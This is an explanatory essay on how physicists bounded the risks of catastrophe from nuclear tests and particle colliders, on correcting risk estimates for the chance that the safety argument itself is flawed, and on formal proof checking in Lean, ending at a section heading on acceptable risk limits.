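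In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, calculated what it would take for a nuclear fire to spread through the oceans. They found that the oceans would need twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain, and that a 20-million-megaton bomb would have to ignite it. The largest bomb ever exploded had a yield of 50 megatons.

A safety factor of 1.6 means that energy losses exceed gains by 60 percent on pessimistic assumptions, but it cannot be converted into odds. Kent asked Bethe about the odds through an intermediary in 2000. Bethe considered the 1946 analysis definitive and thought it allowed no meaningful statement about probabilities, because there was no plausible way to reach the necessary conditions.

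### Gravity and strangelets at RHIC

Jaffe and colleagues could dismiss black holes at RHIC with a similar comparison. They calculated

k = 2GM / Rc²

where M is the mass in a region, R its size, G the constant in Newton's law of gravity and c the speed of light. A black hole forms when k reaches 1. They imagined all the energy of a collision squeezed into 10⁻¹⁵ centimetres, far more tightly than could really happen, and reported a k of 10⁻²². Their inputs actually give about 3 × 10⁻³³, so the published figure overstates the strength of gravity by a factor of some forty billion. The slip makes RHIC look more dangerous than it was, and the conclusion holds either way. Their measure of gravity's quantum effects came to 10⁻³⁴.

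Ruling out a strangelet disaster took a longer argument, because no single number was enough to do it. Jaffe and colleagues identified four conditions that would all have to hold for the first part of the scenario, the production of a dangerous strangelet, and gave reasons to doubt each of them.

- Strange matter must be stable in bulk. Edward Witten had suggested in 1984 that it might be, and the existence of ordinary nuclei doesn't refute this, since a nucleus could turn into strange matter only if many of its quarks changed at once. However, the forces between quarks tend on average to push such matter apart, and searches have found none. Jaffe and colleagues call stability unlikely but not impossible.
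- Very small lumps must also last long enough to do harm, because a collision could not make a large one. A small lump has a lot of surface for its size, and surface costs energy. Theory disfavours lumps lighter than about 10 to 30 protons.
- The lump must prefer a negative charge, so that it attracts nuclei. Strange quarks are negative but also heavier than the others, so strange matter should contain too few of them to be negative overall. Stronger forces between quarks could reverse this, but they would also make the matter less stable. A positive lump would repel nuclei. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that one with a charge of six would fuse with hydrogen at a rate of about 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ per second.
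- The collision must be able to produce such a lump. Strangelets are cold and loosely bound, while the collisions are extremely hot, and physicists have compared the task to making an ice cube in a furnace.

For the last condition they could attach a number. Experiments at the AGS had shown how rarely particles clump together after a collision. Each further proton or neutron makes a clump about fifty times rarer, a factor of 0.02, and each unit of strangeness costs another factor of about 0.2. A pair forms in roughly every collision. A dangerous strangelet with the mass of 20 protons needs 18 more particles and 22 strange quarks, so its chance of forming in one collision is

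0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²² ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶

Over RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions this comes to 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

A product of forty factors is very sensitive to the model behind them. Jaffe and colleagues also cite calculations from a different model, which treats the collision as a hot gas that cools. That model gives a production rate of one in 2 × 10²⁷ collisions for a positively charged strangelet of the same mass with 16 strange quarks. The clumping factors give about 2 × 10⁻⁴² for the same strangelet, more than 10¹⁴ times lower. Both estimates are reassuringly small, and both models predict that production falls as the energy rises, but neither estimate should be taken literally.

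### When the factors share an assumption

Jaffe and colleagues say that a disaster would require several independent theoretical arguments to be wrong at the same time. Independence matters a great deal here, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that each of the four conditions has one chance in a thousand of holding. If they are independent, the chance that all four hold is

(1/1000)⁴ = 10⁻¹²

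Now suppose there is one chance in a thousand that physicists misunderstand quark matter in some general way, and that in this case each condition is as likely to hold as not. This possibility alone contributes

1/1000 × (1/2)⁴ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁵

The risk is now about sixty million times higher, even though each condition on its own can still have a probability of one in a thousand, half from the general misunderstanding and half from other causes.

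The real arguments lie somewhere between these cases. The arguments about bulk stability, small lumps and charge all use simplified models of quark matter, because the underlying theory is too hard to solve at the relevant densities. A serious flaw in the models could undermine all three. The argument about production is more independent of the others, since it rests largely on heat and on accelerator data. In one respect, the conditions for a disaster are even less likely to occur together than if they were independent, because the strong forces that would make a strangelet negatively charged would also tend to break it up.

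Jaffe and colleagues relied on theory only where it gave a margin of many orders of magnitude. For example, they noticed that a strangelet might stop growing by itself, either because it settled into a stable, positively charged form or because the energy released broke it apart. They could not calculate how likely this was, so they left it out of the safety case.

### Black holes at the LHC

The gravity calculation for RHIC assumes that gravity is as weak over tiny distances as it is over the distances where people have measured it. That assumption fails in some theories, in which space has extra dimensions, curled up too small to notice, and gravity spreads into them. Gravity would then be much stronger at very short range than Newton's law predicts, and collisions at energies of a few TeV (trillion electronvolts) might make microscopic black holes. The LHC, at 14 TeV, might be powerful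 enough to make them.

Giddings and Mangano (2008) answered this concern in *Astrophysical Implications of Hypothetical Stable TeV-Scale Black Holes*. They gave a reason why the black holes should be harmless, then assumed that reason was wrong and looked for another that did not depend on it.

Giddings and Mangano first considered evaporation. Stephen Hawking had calculated that black holes radiate energy and shrink, and microscopic ones should evaporate almost instantly. Nobody has observed this, and Giddings and Mangano concede that Hawking's original derivation used assumptions that apparently do not hold. But other physicists have since reached the same result in different ways, and a more general argument supports it. In quantum mechanics, a heavy object decays into lighter ones unless a conservation law prevents it. A black hole made by colliding quarks would have no conserved property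 that ordinary particles could not carry away, so no conservation law would prevent its decay. The natural timescale for that decay is about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

Suppose, though, that microscopic black holes are stable. Most would start with an electric charge, because the quarks that make them are charged. Charged objects moving through matter lose energy at a well-understood rate that depends on their charge and speed, not their internal structure. Giddings and Mangano estimated that the Earth would stop charged black holes with masses of up to about 7 TeV (physicists state such masses as energies), and that the Sun would stop even those well above 100 TeV. If the LHC can make such black holes, cosmic rays have been making them for billions of years, and many have come to rest in the Earth and the Sun without harming either. The difference in speed between black holes made by cosmic rays and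 those made in a collider usually weakens the cosmic ray argument, but it does not matter for black holes that stop.

The black holes might lose their charge, however. A very strong electric field can create pairs of particles from empty space, and this process, the Schwinger mechanism, would quickly neutralise a black hole. It follows from much the same quantum principles as evaporation, and Giddings and Mangano know of no consistent theory in which black holes discharge but do not evaporate. They could not strictly exclude one, because the Schwinger mechanism works outside the horizon, the boundary from which nothing can return, while evaporation involves the horizon itself. If physicists have misunderstood horizons, black holes could discharge without evaporating.

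A neutral, stable black hole interacts with matter only through gravity. If a cosmic ray made one with a mass of 14 TeV, its energy would be more than 7,000 times that, and it would collide with only about one particle on its way through the Earth. Even the Sun could not stop it. Most neutral black holes made at the LHC would also escape, but a few might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them. The survival of the Earth and Sun is no evidence about whether these slow ones are dangerous, so Giddings and Mangano calculated how fast a captured one would grow.

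A black hole this small would hardly grow if it absorbed only the particles that ran into it. To become dangerous, it would have to draw in matter from distances much greater than its own size, against the electrical forces that hold atoms in place. Well-tested physics applies at those distances, so physicists can calculate the black hole's growth without knowing what happens inside it.

The result depends mainly on the crossover radius, the distance at which gravity changes from its strong short-range form to its ordinary form. With a larger crossover radius, strong gravity reaches further and the black hole grows faster. Giddings and Mangano give the radius in angstroms (Å). One angstrom is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the radius of an atom.

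For the Earth, Giddings and Mangano assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible. If the crossover radius is below about 200 Å, even this growth is too slow to matter within the natural lifetime of the solar system. Above 200 Å it might not be, so they turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, the remains of dead stars, which can stop even neutral black holes. For these they assumed the slowest possible growth. They found that if the crossover radius were above about 15 Å, the black holes would have destroyed stars that astronomers know have lasted a billion years or more.

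| Crossover radius | Growth inside the Earth | Evidence from old dense stars |
|---|---|---|
| Below 15 Å | Too slow to matter | No limit |
| 15 to 200 Å | Too slow to matter | Such black holes do not exist |
| Above 200 Å | Possibly fast enough to matter | Such black holes do not exist |

One argument covers all radii below 200 Å and the other covers all radii above 15 Å, so at least one applies to any possible radius, and both apply between 15 and 200 Å. Some radii would be left uncovered only if the two limits were wrong, in the unfavourable directions, by a combined factor of more than 13.

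In the simplest theories with eight or more dimensions, counting time as one, the crossover radius is below 1 Å and black holes would grow slowly enough that the Earth would be safe. With fewer dimensions, the argument needs evidence from stars, which takes more work to establish. If the most energetic cosmic rays were mostly heavy nuclei, each proton or neutron in them would carry less energy and they would make fewer black holes. Giddings and Mangano assumed heavy nuclei, although the evidence increasingly pointed to protons. The strong magnetic fields around dense stars also keep out some of the most energetic cosmic rays. For neutron stars, Giddings and Mangano therefore also considered black holes made when cosmic rays strike a companion star. These black holes are neutral, so they can pass through the neutron star's magnetic field.

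They also had to consider whether radiation from infalling matter would push other matter away and slow a black hole's growth. This would make the Earth safer but weaken the evidence from stars, because a white dwarf could then contain a black hole and still survive for a very long time. They examined the effect in both the Earth and white dwarfs and argued that it would not limit growth in this way.

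Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Their case is stronger than a product of small probabilities because they did not have to assume that its layers were independent. The calculations for the Earth and for dense stars assume that the black holes have not evaporated and have lost their charge, so a mistake about horizons that invalidated both earlier arguments would not affect the last one. That last argument does require that cosmic rays make black holes at the calculated rate, that gravity behaves at a distance in roughly one of the ways they considered, and that the extra dimensions do not affect the other forces.

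### A collider seven times as powerful

CERN has considered a successor to the LHC that could reach 100 TeV. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, repeated the analysis for such a machine, again assuming that black holes do not evaporate. They found that a black hole would take longer than the lifetime of the solar system to consume the Earth in theories with seven or more dimensions, but might take only 10⁵ to 10⁶ years in theories with six. Theories with five dimensions gave similar times but required extreme fine-tuning, so they concentrated on six.

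Evidence from stars is harder to use at higher energies. Black holes made by more energetic cosmic rays move faster, and a white dwarf might not contain enough matter to stop them all. A black hole crossing a neutron star passes through more than a thousand times as much matter, so the star would stop practically any of them, but its magnetic field keeps the most energetic cosmic rays from reaching the surface. Sokolov and Pshirkov therefore considered other ways these black holes could form naturally. They ruled out stable charged black holes entirely. For neutral ones, they used the survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars to set new limits on the energy at which gravity becomes strong.

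They also found a simplification in the LHC study that was not cautious, even though the study set out to make the worst assumption at every uncertain point. Giddings and Mangano had estimated how many black holes the Earth would capture by assuming they all had the lowest possible mass. For the 100 TeV machine, the same assumption would undercount the captured black holes, giving only about half to seven-tenths of the total. The LHC conclusion still holds because Giddings and Mangano had allowed for some captures anyway and argued that even a captured black hole would do no harm.

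Sokolov and Pshirkov give another reason to think the whole scenario is impossible. The doubts about evaporation concern black holes so small that unknown quantum effects might dominate. If such a black hole gained enough mass, Hawking's calculation would apply, and the black hole would evaporate faster than it could grow.

### Where theory runs out

All these calculations start from a mechanism that somebody has named. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller examined the fusion reactions most likely to feed a fire, but Wiescher and Langanke point out that they did not consider the reaction in which neutrons from a nuclear explosion turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon. By the 1960s, weapons tests had doubled the proportion of radioactive carbon in the atmosphere. This reaction could not have set the air alight, so it does not affect their conclusion, but their analysis had missed a change to the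 whole atmosphere. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did recognise that their argument covered only a spreading fire, and warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause worldwide catastrophe through its shock and radioactive contamination.

Theory is also least tested under the conditions that make an experiment worth doing. Experimenters have directly checked Newton's law of gravity only down to some tens of micrometres, but the RHIC review applied it at a distance more than a trillion times smaller. If the law holds there, gravity becomes strong at an energy nearly 10¹⁷ times that of RHIC's particle collisions. That margin depends on the theory. If there are extra dimensions of the kind that Giddings and Mangano considered, a possibility physicists took seriously, the factor could be as low as five. RHIC would still have been safe from black holes, because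 other accelerators had already collided particles at higher energies without making any.

Jaffe and colleagues replied to such objections that no limit survives "arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". They thought it reasonable to expect that the laws of physics would not break down in bizarre ways when a machine moved slightly beyond conditions physicists had already explored. Some such expectation is unavoidable, even in the cosmic ray argument. But someone has to judge which assumptions are too poor to consider, and the people best able to judge are usually those whose theories are in question.

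Giddings and Mangano dealt with this better. They believed that a stable microscopic black hole would contradict basic quantum principles, but they worked out what would happen if one could exist. A reader who distrusts their view of quantum gravity can therefore still accept their conclusion. They needed some ninety pages to address this one doubt, and they could do so only because it was specific enough to calculate with. A theorist could not do the same for a fear as general as Cogill's.

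## Allowing for the chance that the safety argument is wrong

Giddings and Mangano could allow for a doubt that somebody had already raised. Nobody can do this for a mistake they have not noticed, and safety reviews contain such mistakes. The RHIC review's error about the strength of gravity happened to exaggerate the danger, but the next error might hide it. A published risk figure normally leaves out the chance of an argument error, a flaw in the theory, model or calculation behind the figure.

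### From one in a billion to one in a million

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to put that chance back in. Write X for "the catastrophe occurs" and A for "the safety argument is sound". The rules of probability then give

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given".

- P(X) is the probability of catastrophe, all things considered.
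- P(X|A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. This is the figure that a safety report gives.
- P(A) is the probability that the argument is sound, and P(not A), which equals 1 − P(A), is the probability that it is flawed.
- P(X|not A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so Ord and colleagues give it only one chance in a thousand of being flawed. They also suppose that a catastrophe would be unlikely even then, and put that chance at one in a thousand too. The total is

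10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of this comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been flawed. A more reassuring report would not help, because if it had put the risk at one in a trillion, or called the catastrophe impossible, the total would still be one in a million.

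The correction matters only when the reported risk is very small and the possible loss is very large. It would hardly change a reported risk of 10 percent. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire is too small to matter, but the same extra chance of a billion deaths adds a thousand expected deaths.

### Theory, model and calculation

To make P(A) easier to judge, Ord and colleagues split it into three parts. Take the risk that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth. The theory is Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity, which is too general to answer the question by itself. The model applies the theory to this asteroid, using its measured position, speed and mass, and somebody has to decide whether to include the pull of the other planets. The calculation then turns the model into a number. With T for "the theory is adequate", M for "the model is adequate" and C for "the calculation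 is correct", the probability that the whole argument is sound is

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

"Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's theory is not strictly correct, but it is adequate for most asteroids. It fails completely for electrons in an atom.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth shows how a theory can fail. In the nineteenth century, Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the rate at which rock conducts heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. It is more than a hundred times older. Kelvin had left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered. Ord and colleagues note that the same omission today would be a failure of the model, because the theory now includes radioactivity. The line between theory and model therefore shifts as knowledge grows. The formula has to use P(M|T) because the two can fail together.

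The Castle Bravo bomb test of 1 March 1954 yielded 15 megatons, when its designers at Los Alamos had expected 4 to 8. They were some of the best physicists in the world, and they knew the problem was dangerous. They understood the nuclear physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

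Calculations usually fail because of ordinary mistakes. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In another case, a data-processing mistake reversed the handedness of several protein structures, and the researchers had to retract five prominent papers. Such mistakes are the easiest to catch because a second person who redoes the work will often get a different answer, whereas redoing Kelvin's arithmetic would have given the same wrong age.

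### How often arguments fail

No one has measured how often risk assessments contain serious errors, so Ord and colleagues looked for substitutes, including the rate at which journals retract papers. In MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research, the raw rate was about one paper in 16,000 (6.3 × 10⁻⁵). A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between one in a thousand and one in a hundred if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues took this as a sign that P(not A) is above one in a thousand.

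That inference is a little hasty. They report that only 62 percent of retractions between 1982 and 2002 were due to honest error, which lowers the range to between 0.06 and 0.6 percent. They also grant that physics may be less prone to error than more applied fields. But many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws could be well above these figures. Retractions show at most that one in a million would be far too optimistic an estimate of the chance that an ordinary published argument is seriously flawed.

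Ord and colleagues based their estimate of the rate of calculation errors on hospitals, where staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1 to 2 percent of the time. They reasoned that people who assess risks have more time and are better at arithmetic, though probably not by many orders of magnitude, and chose a one-in-a-thousand chance of error per simple calculation. This is little more than an informed guess, because a nurse on a busy ward works under very different conditions from a physicist with months to check a paper. Another study they cite found mistakes in about 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Most were rounding and copying errors, which need not affect a paper's conclusion.

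The LHC itself provides better evidence about errors in physics. One of its magnet units burst during a test in 2007 because the designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, quotes the director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that built the magnet, who was "dumbfounded" that four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had also missed the mistake. We can't estimate an error rate from one case, but it shows that expert physicists can check a design repeatedly and still miss something elementary.

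Long arguments give errors more places to hide. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the supernova argument by Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, which put the risk from RHIC below 2 × 10⁻⁸. If each step had one chance in ten thousand of containing an error, the chance of at least one would be

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)³⁰ ≈ 0.003

or 0.3 percent. Ord and colleagues say that this would easily overshadow the risk estimate. The comparison needs one more factor, however, because 0.3 percent is the chance of a flaw and 2 × 10⁻⁸ is a ceiling on the chance of a disaster. The error term exceeds the ceiling only if the chance of disaster, given a flaw, is above about one in 150,000. Many errors would also do little damage. If Dar and colleagues had miscounted the stars in a galaxy by a factor of two, for instance, their ceiling would have moved by about the same factor. A bad assumption about how easily strangelets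 break up could move it a thousandfold, so the number of steps is a poorer guide to the danger than the weakest one.

### What a computer check can remove

Since 2025, AI systems have made it much easier to count the errors in a long published argument by translating proofs into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. The largest test so far is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of a kind of mathematical symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced a complete checked version in 24 days.

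The published proof contained many errors, most of them minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions. Axiom also counted 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record, or about one every 440 pages. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it by another route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

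This evidence bears on both factors in the error term, P(not A) and P(X|not A). The 15,000 pages almost certainly contained an error, yet the main conclusion survived. Because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, a high P(not A) is not alarming by itself and must be multiplied by P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

Some published arguments turn out to be wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers written by one of its AI models and withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems* (2026) attributes all three withdrawals to a single sign error, which broke the argument of one paper and a construction that the other two depended on.

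*Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (Tooby-Smith, 2026) reports an error in a widely cited 2006 paper about an extension of the standard model of particle physics. The 2006 paper gave a condition that was supposed to guarantee that the energy of certain fields can't fall without limit. In effect, the condition only ensures that the energy has a floor in each direction separately. Tooby-Smith found an example that meets the condition, but in which the floors get lower without end from one direction to the next, so the energy has no floor overall. The main theorem was therefore false, although the error affects only borderline cases and should have little effect on later work. Tooby-Smith had picked the paper because it seemed likely to be correct, and it was one of the first physics research papers that anyone had tried to check with a proof-checking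 program. One failure in a handful of attempts can't establish a rate, but it suggests that one in ten thousand is too low an estimate of the chance that a theoretical physics paper contains a mathematical error.

A check in Lean almost eliminates errors of this sort, but Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes a few ways it can still mislead. The main one is that the formal statement may not mean what people think it means. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so a careless version of the theorem is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean raises no error when given the careless statement, though it rejects any proof of it. Xena found that for about 38 of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem.

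The proof checked in Lean may also differ from the one in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow. In such cases the theorem is still proved, but the written argument has not been checked. Lean itself can also have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that let Lean accept an invalid short proof of the theorem.

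For a physical risk, the larger limitation is that Lean checks only whether conclusions follow from the starting assumptions, not whether those assumptions are true. If the Castle Bravo team had checked every line of their calculation by computer, their model would still have left out lithium-7. Suppose that the theory, model and calculation each have a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. The argument then has about a three in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a perfect check of the calculation would reduce that only to about two in a thousand.

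### How the official reasons for collider safety changed

The short history of the safety case for colliders shows how such arguments fare in practice. In *The Black Hole Case*, the legal scholar Eric Johnson traced what physicists said about black holes between 1999 and 2008.

| Year | Reason given for safety | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | No accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole | In 2001 two teams calculated that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions |
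| 2003 | Black holes would evaporate at once | In 2004 William Unruh and Ralf Schützhold called evaporation "an open question" |
| 2008 | Black holes would grow too slowly, or old dense stars rule them out | Rainer Plaga argued that some risk remained |

The 1999 committee called a dangerous accelerator "a pipe dream". Two years later Steven Giddings, who later wrote the 2008 analysis with Mangano, suggested that the LHC might produce a black hole every second. Unruh's doubts carried weight because he had helped establish the theory of black hole evaporation.

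Johnson thinks this history should make outsiders wary, because the physicists replaced each argument within a few years and presented each new one with the same conviction. The wording also grew stronger as the 2008 analysis moved up through CERN. Giddings and Mangano found no risk "of any significance", the safety group wrote of "no conceivable danger", and CERN's Scientific Policy Committee spoke of "excluding any possibility" of danger. Johnson adds that John Ellis, a member of the safety group, told *Physics World* in 2010 that the reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion".

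Ellis's remark is less damning than it sounds, because he explained in the same interview that physicists examine each new speculation to see why it poses no risk, and that the answer "always comes back to the cosmic-ray argument". That argument dates from 1983, long before any of the changes. On this view, the basic reason for confidence stayed the same while theorists worked out how it applied to each new idea. Unruh told the *New York Times* that people who cited the 2004 paper against the LHC had missed the point, because physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate.

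Both sides are partly right. Johnson describes the evaporation argument as abandoned, but Ord and colleagues point out that Giddings and Mangano kept it as the first of their three layers of argument. "Abandoned" better describes the 1999 assurance, at least as a general claim about future machines. Ellis claims continuity, but the 1983 cosmic ray argument concerned vacuum decay and did not rely on dense stars capturing anything. Extending it to slow, neutral black holes took a new and complicated analysis.

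Plaga, an astrophysicist, had two objections to that analysis. The first relied on a different model of black holes, in which a small one could release energy like a series of nuclear explosions. Giddings and Mangano replied within three weeks that Plaga had applied a formula inconsistently, and the physicists who had proposed the model later argued that it implied no danger. Giddings and Mangano did not address Plaga's second objection in their reply, which was that black holes smaller than they had assumed might pass through white dwarfs.

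The record is poor for P(A), because two of the three arguments needed replacing or reinforcing within about two years. It is better for P(X|not A), because neither repair uncovered an actual danger. Three related arguments are too few to estimate either probability. The LHC's first weeks of operation could not settle the matter either, although Ellis had told colleagues in 2008 that they would. *The Black Hole Case* notes that a stable black hole might sit in the Earth unnoticed for a very long time.

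### Objections to the correction

An obvious difficulty is that P(X|not A) is a guess. Ord and colleagues agree that people have very little idea of its value, so they turned the question round and asked how low it would have to be for the LHC to be acceptable. Suppose, for illustration, that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of disaster must be below

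1,000 / 6,500,000,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷

If the safety argument has a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed, then P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe given a flawed argument, must be below 0.15 percent. Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument, and concluded that the 2008 safety report should not be the final assessment of the risk.

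This is the weakest step in their case. A flaw in an argument for safety takes us back roughly to what we would have believed without the argument, and isn't itself evidence of danger. What we would have believed depends on the fear in question. For the LHC to destroy the Earth, space would need extra dimensions of a suitable kind, and black holes would have to form, fail to evaporate and grow fast. A physicist could reasonably put the chance of all that below 0.15 percent before considering the evidence from white dwarfs. But that estimate rests on another argument, which can also be wrong. Ord and colleagues can fairly ask that somebody make this second argument openly, so that others can check it.

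Some people object that extra uncertainty should be able to lower a risk as well as raise it. Rearranging the formula shows when it does each:

P(X) − P(X|A) = P(not A) × [P(X|not A) − P(X|A)]

The correction raises the reported figure whenever a catastrophe is more likely with a flawed argument than with a sound one. If the reported figure is one in a billion, almost any value for P(X|not A) will be higher. Very high figures move the other way. Suppose somebody argues that a catastrophe is 99.9 percent certain, that the argument has one chance in ten of being flawed, and that without it the risk would be 20 percent. The corrected figure is

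0.999 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 ≈ 0.92

so the same reasoning that weakens an assurance of safety also weakens a prophecy of certain doom, including one about AI.

The correction does not always raise a very low figure. If the figure is an upper bound built on worst-case assumptions, the true risk may be far below it whether or not the argument is sound. Someone who puts the chance of a dangerous strangelet at one in a trillion on other grounds has no reason to go above 2 × 10⁻⁸ just because the supernova argument might contain a mistake. Some tiny probabilities are also well tested. Ord and colleagues cite a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that nobody could run a lottery if people were unable to predict probabilities below one in a million. Lottery organisers can check their predictions against thousands of draws, which people assessing the risk of a planetary catastrophe cannot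 do.

Critics can also turn the correction on the paper that proposed it, since Ord and colleagues might have made a mistake too. They accept this and suppose, very pessimistically, that there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and people should take safety reports at face value. The risk in their first example is then

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

which is still a hundred times the reported figure. The reply works because the larger of two very unequal numbers dominates an average. That is also a reason for caution, because anyone who gives a little credence to an alarming argument can inflate almost any small risk in the same way. The defence is to ask for reasons behind the alarming number as well as the reassuring one.

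### Why several arguments are better than one

If any argument can be wrong, the error term never disappears, but further arguments can shrink it. Suppose two arguments each show that a catastrophe cannot happen, and each has one chance in a thousand of being flawed. If their flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 10⁻⁶

If P(X|not A) stays at one in a thousand, the error term falls from one in a million to one in a billion. Ord and colleagues therefore praise the 2008 analysis of black holes, in which each layer of argument covers part of the risk that remains if the previous layer fails.

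Shared assumptions limit the gain, as they did for the four conditions for making a dangerous strangelet. If a tenth of each argument's chance of failure comes from a theory that both use, the joint chance of failure cannot fall below one in ten thousand, however many more arguments people build on that theory. Two of OpenAI's withdrawn papers failed this way because they relied on the same bad construction. The four reviews of the LHC magnet probably did too, since four independent teams would be unlikely to all overlook the same simple forces by chance.

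Different kinds of checking therefore protect against different errors. Repeating a calculation, or checking it by computer, guards against calculation mistakes. A second model, built by people who had not seen the first, might have caught the missing lithium-7. Only an argument that does not rely on the theory protects against a failure like Kelvin's, and such arguments are the hardest to find.

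Ord and colleagues also recommend testing an estimate against smaller, more frequent accidents when the same method predicts them. They endorse a proposal made by the physicist Francesco Calogero in 2000, in which one team of experts assesses the risk as objectively as it can, another tries to show that the danger is real, and the two criticise each other's work over several rounds. This is meant to counter people's tendency to find the answer they hope for. Ord and colleagues think methods like these could often cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude. That seems achievable for slips and careless modelling, but if both teams learned the same physics, neither is likely to notice what is missing from it.

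## How small the risk must be and who must show it

However well experts check a safety argument, some chance of disaster remains, and somebody has to decide whether it is small enough to accept. The physicists who reviewed RHIC calculated upper bounds on the risk without first deciding how low those bounds had to be. Kent complained that nobody seemed to have seriously examined how low was low enough, and tried to answer this by comparing the bounds with risks that society already refuses to take.

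### From 120 deaths to a limit

Kent began with the supernova argument's upper limit on the risk, 2 × 10⁻⁸, which allows 120 expected deaths. For each person this is a one in fifty million chance of dying, which worries hardly anyone and is about the risk Americans run from sharks every year. But Kent thought it clear that RHIC would never have won political approval if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public, perhaps through a radiation leak. He guessed that most people would set the acceptable number of deaths below ten.

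Kent used two principles from risk analysis to compare a tiny chance of killing everyone with 120 certain deaths. The first is that losing N lives is at least N times as bad as losing one. The second is that a gamble is at least as bad as a certain loss of the same average size, which is why it can make sense to buy insurance even though the insurer expects to profit. If both hold, a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of six billion deaths is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths.

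On this test a risk is negligible only if it allows far less than one expected death, which means a probability well below

1 / 6,000,000,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰

Only one of the upper bounds Kent considered, the most optimistic lunar bound of 2 × 10⁻¹¹, is below that threshold, and it still allows an expected death toll of about one eighth.

Radiation rules are far stricter. For nuclear waste sites, Britain's National Radiological Protection Board capped the risk from rare natural events that could cause severe harm at one in a million per year. Accidents of the kind these rules cover would typically kill fewer than ten people, and Kent took five as a representative number. That makes 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year, and the same standard applied to six billion people gives

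5 × 10⁻⁶ / 6,000,000,000 ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year

Kent argued that the limit for a global catastrophe should be far lower still, because people are averse to risk. The supernova bound on the risk is 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, which is two million times Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵.

All this counts only people alive today. If ten billion people at a time, each living a hundred years, could inhabit the Earth for another billion years, its destruction would prevent

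10¹⁰ × 10⁹ / 10² = 10¹⁷ lives

This is ten million times the present population, so the limit falls to 10⁻²² a year. Kent admitted that this step was controversial, partly because it is unclear who suffers the loss when people never come to exist. The Board's guidelines require equal protection for future generations, but they protect people who will be alive when the waste leaks. They don't imply that someone never being born counts as a death.

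Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, make a related objection to research on human extinction. They argue that many people may not regard possible future lives as morally equal to existing ones, and that a small, unrepresentative group should not build its own view into assessments that affect everyone. Kent would agree at least that policy should follow the majority's view, whatever it is. The limit of 10⁻²² therefore depends on an unsettled moral question, but the supernova ceiling fails the simpler tests however that question is answered.

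### A "comfortable margin of error"

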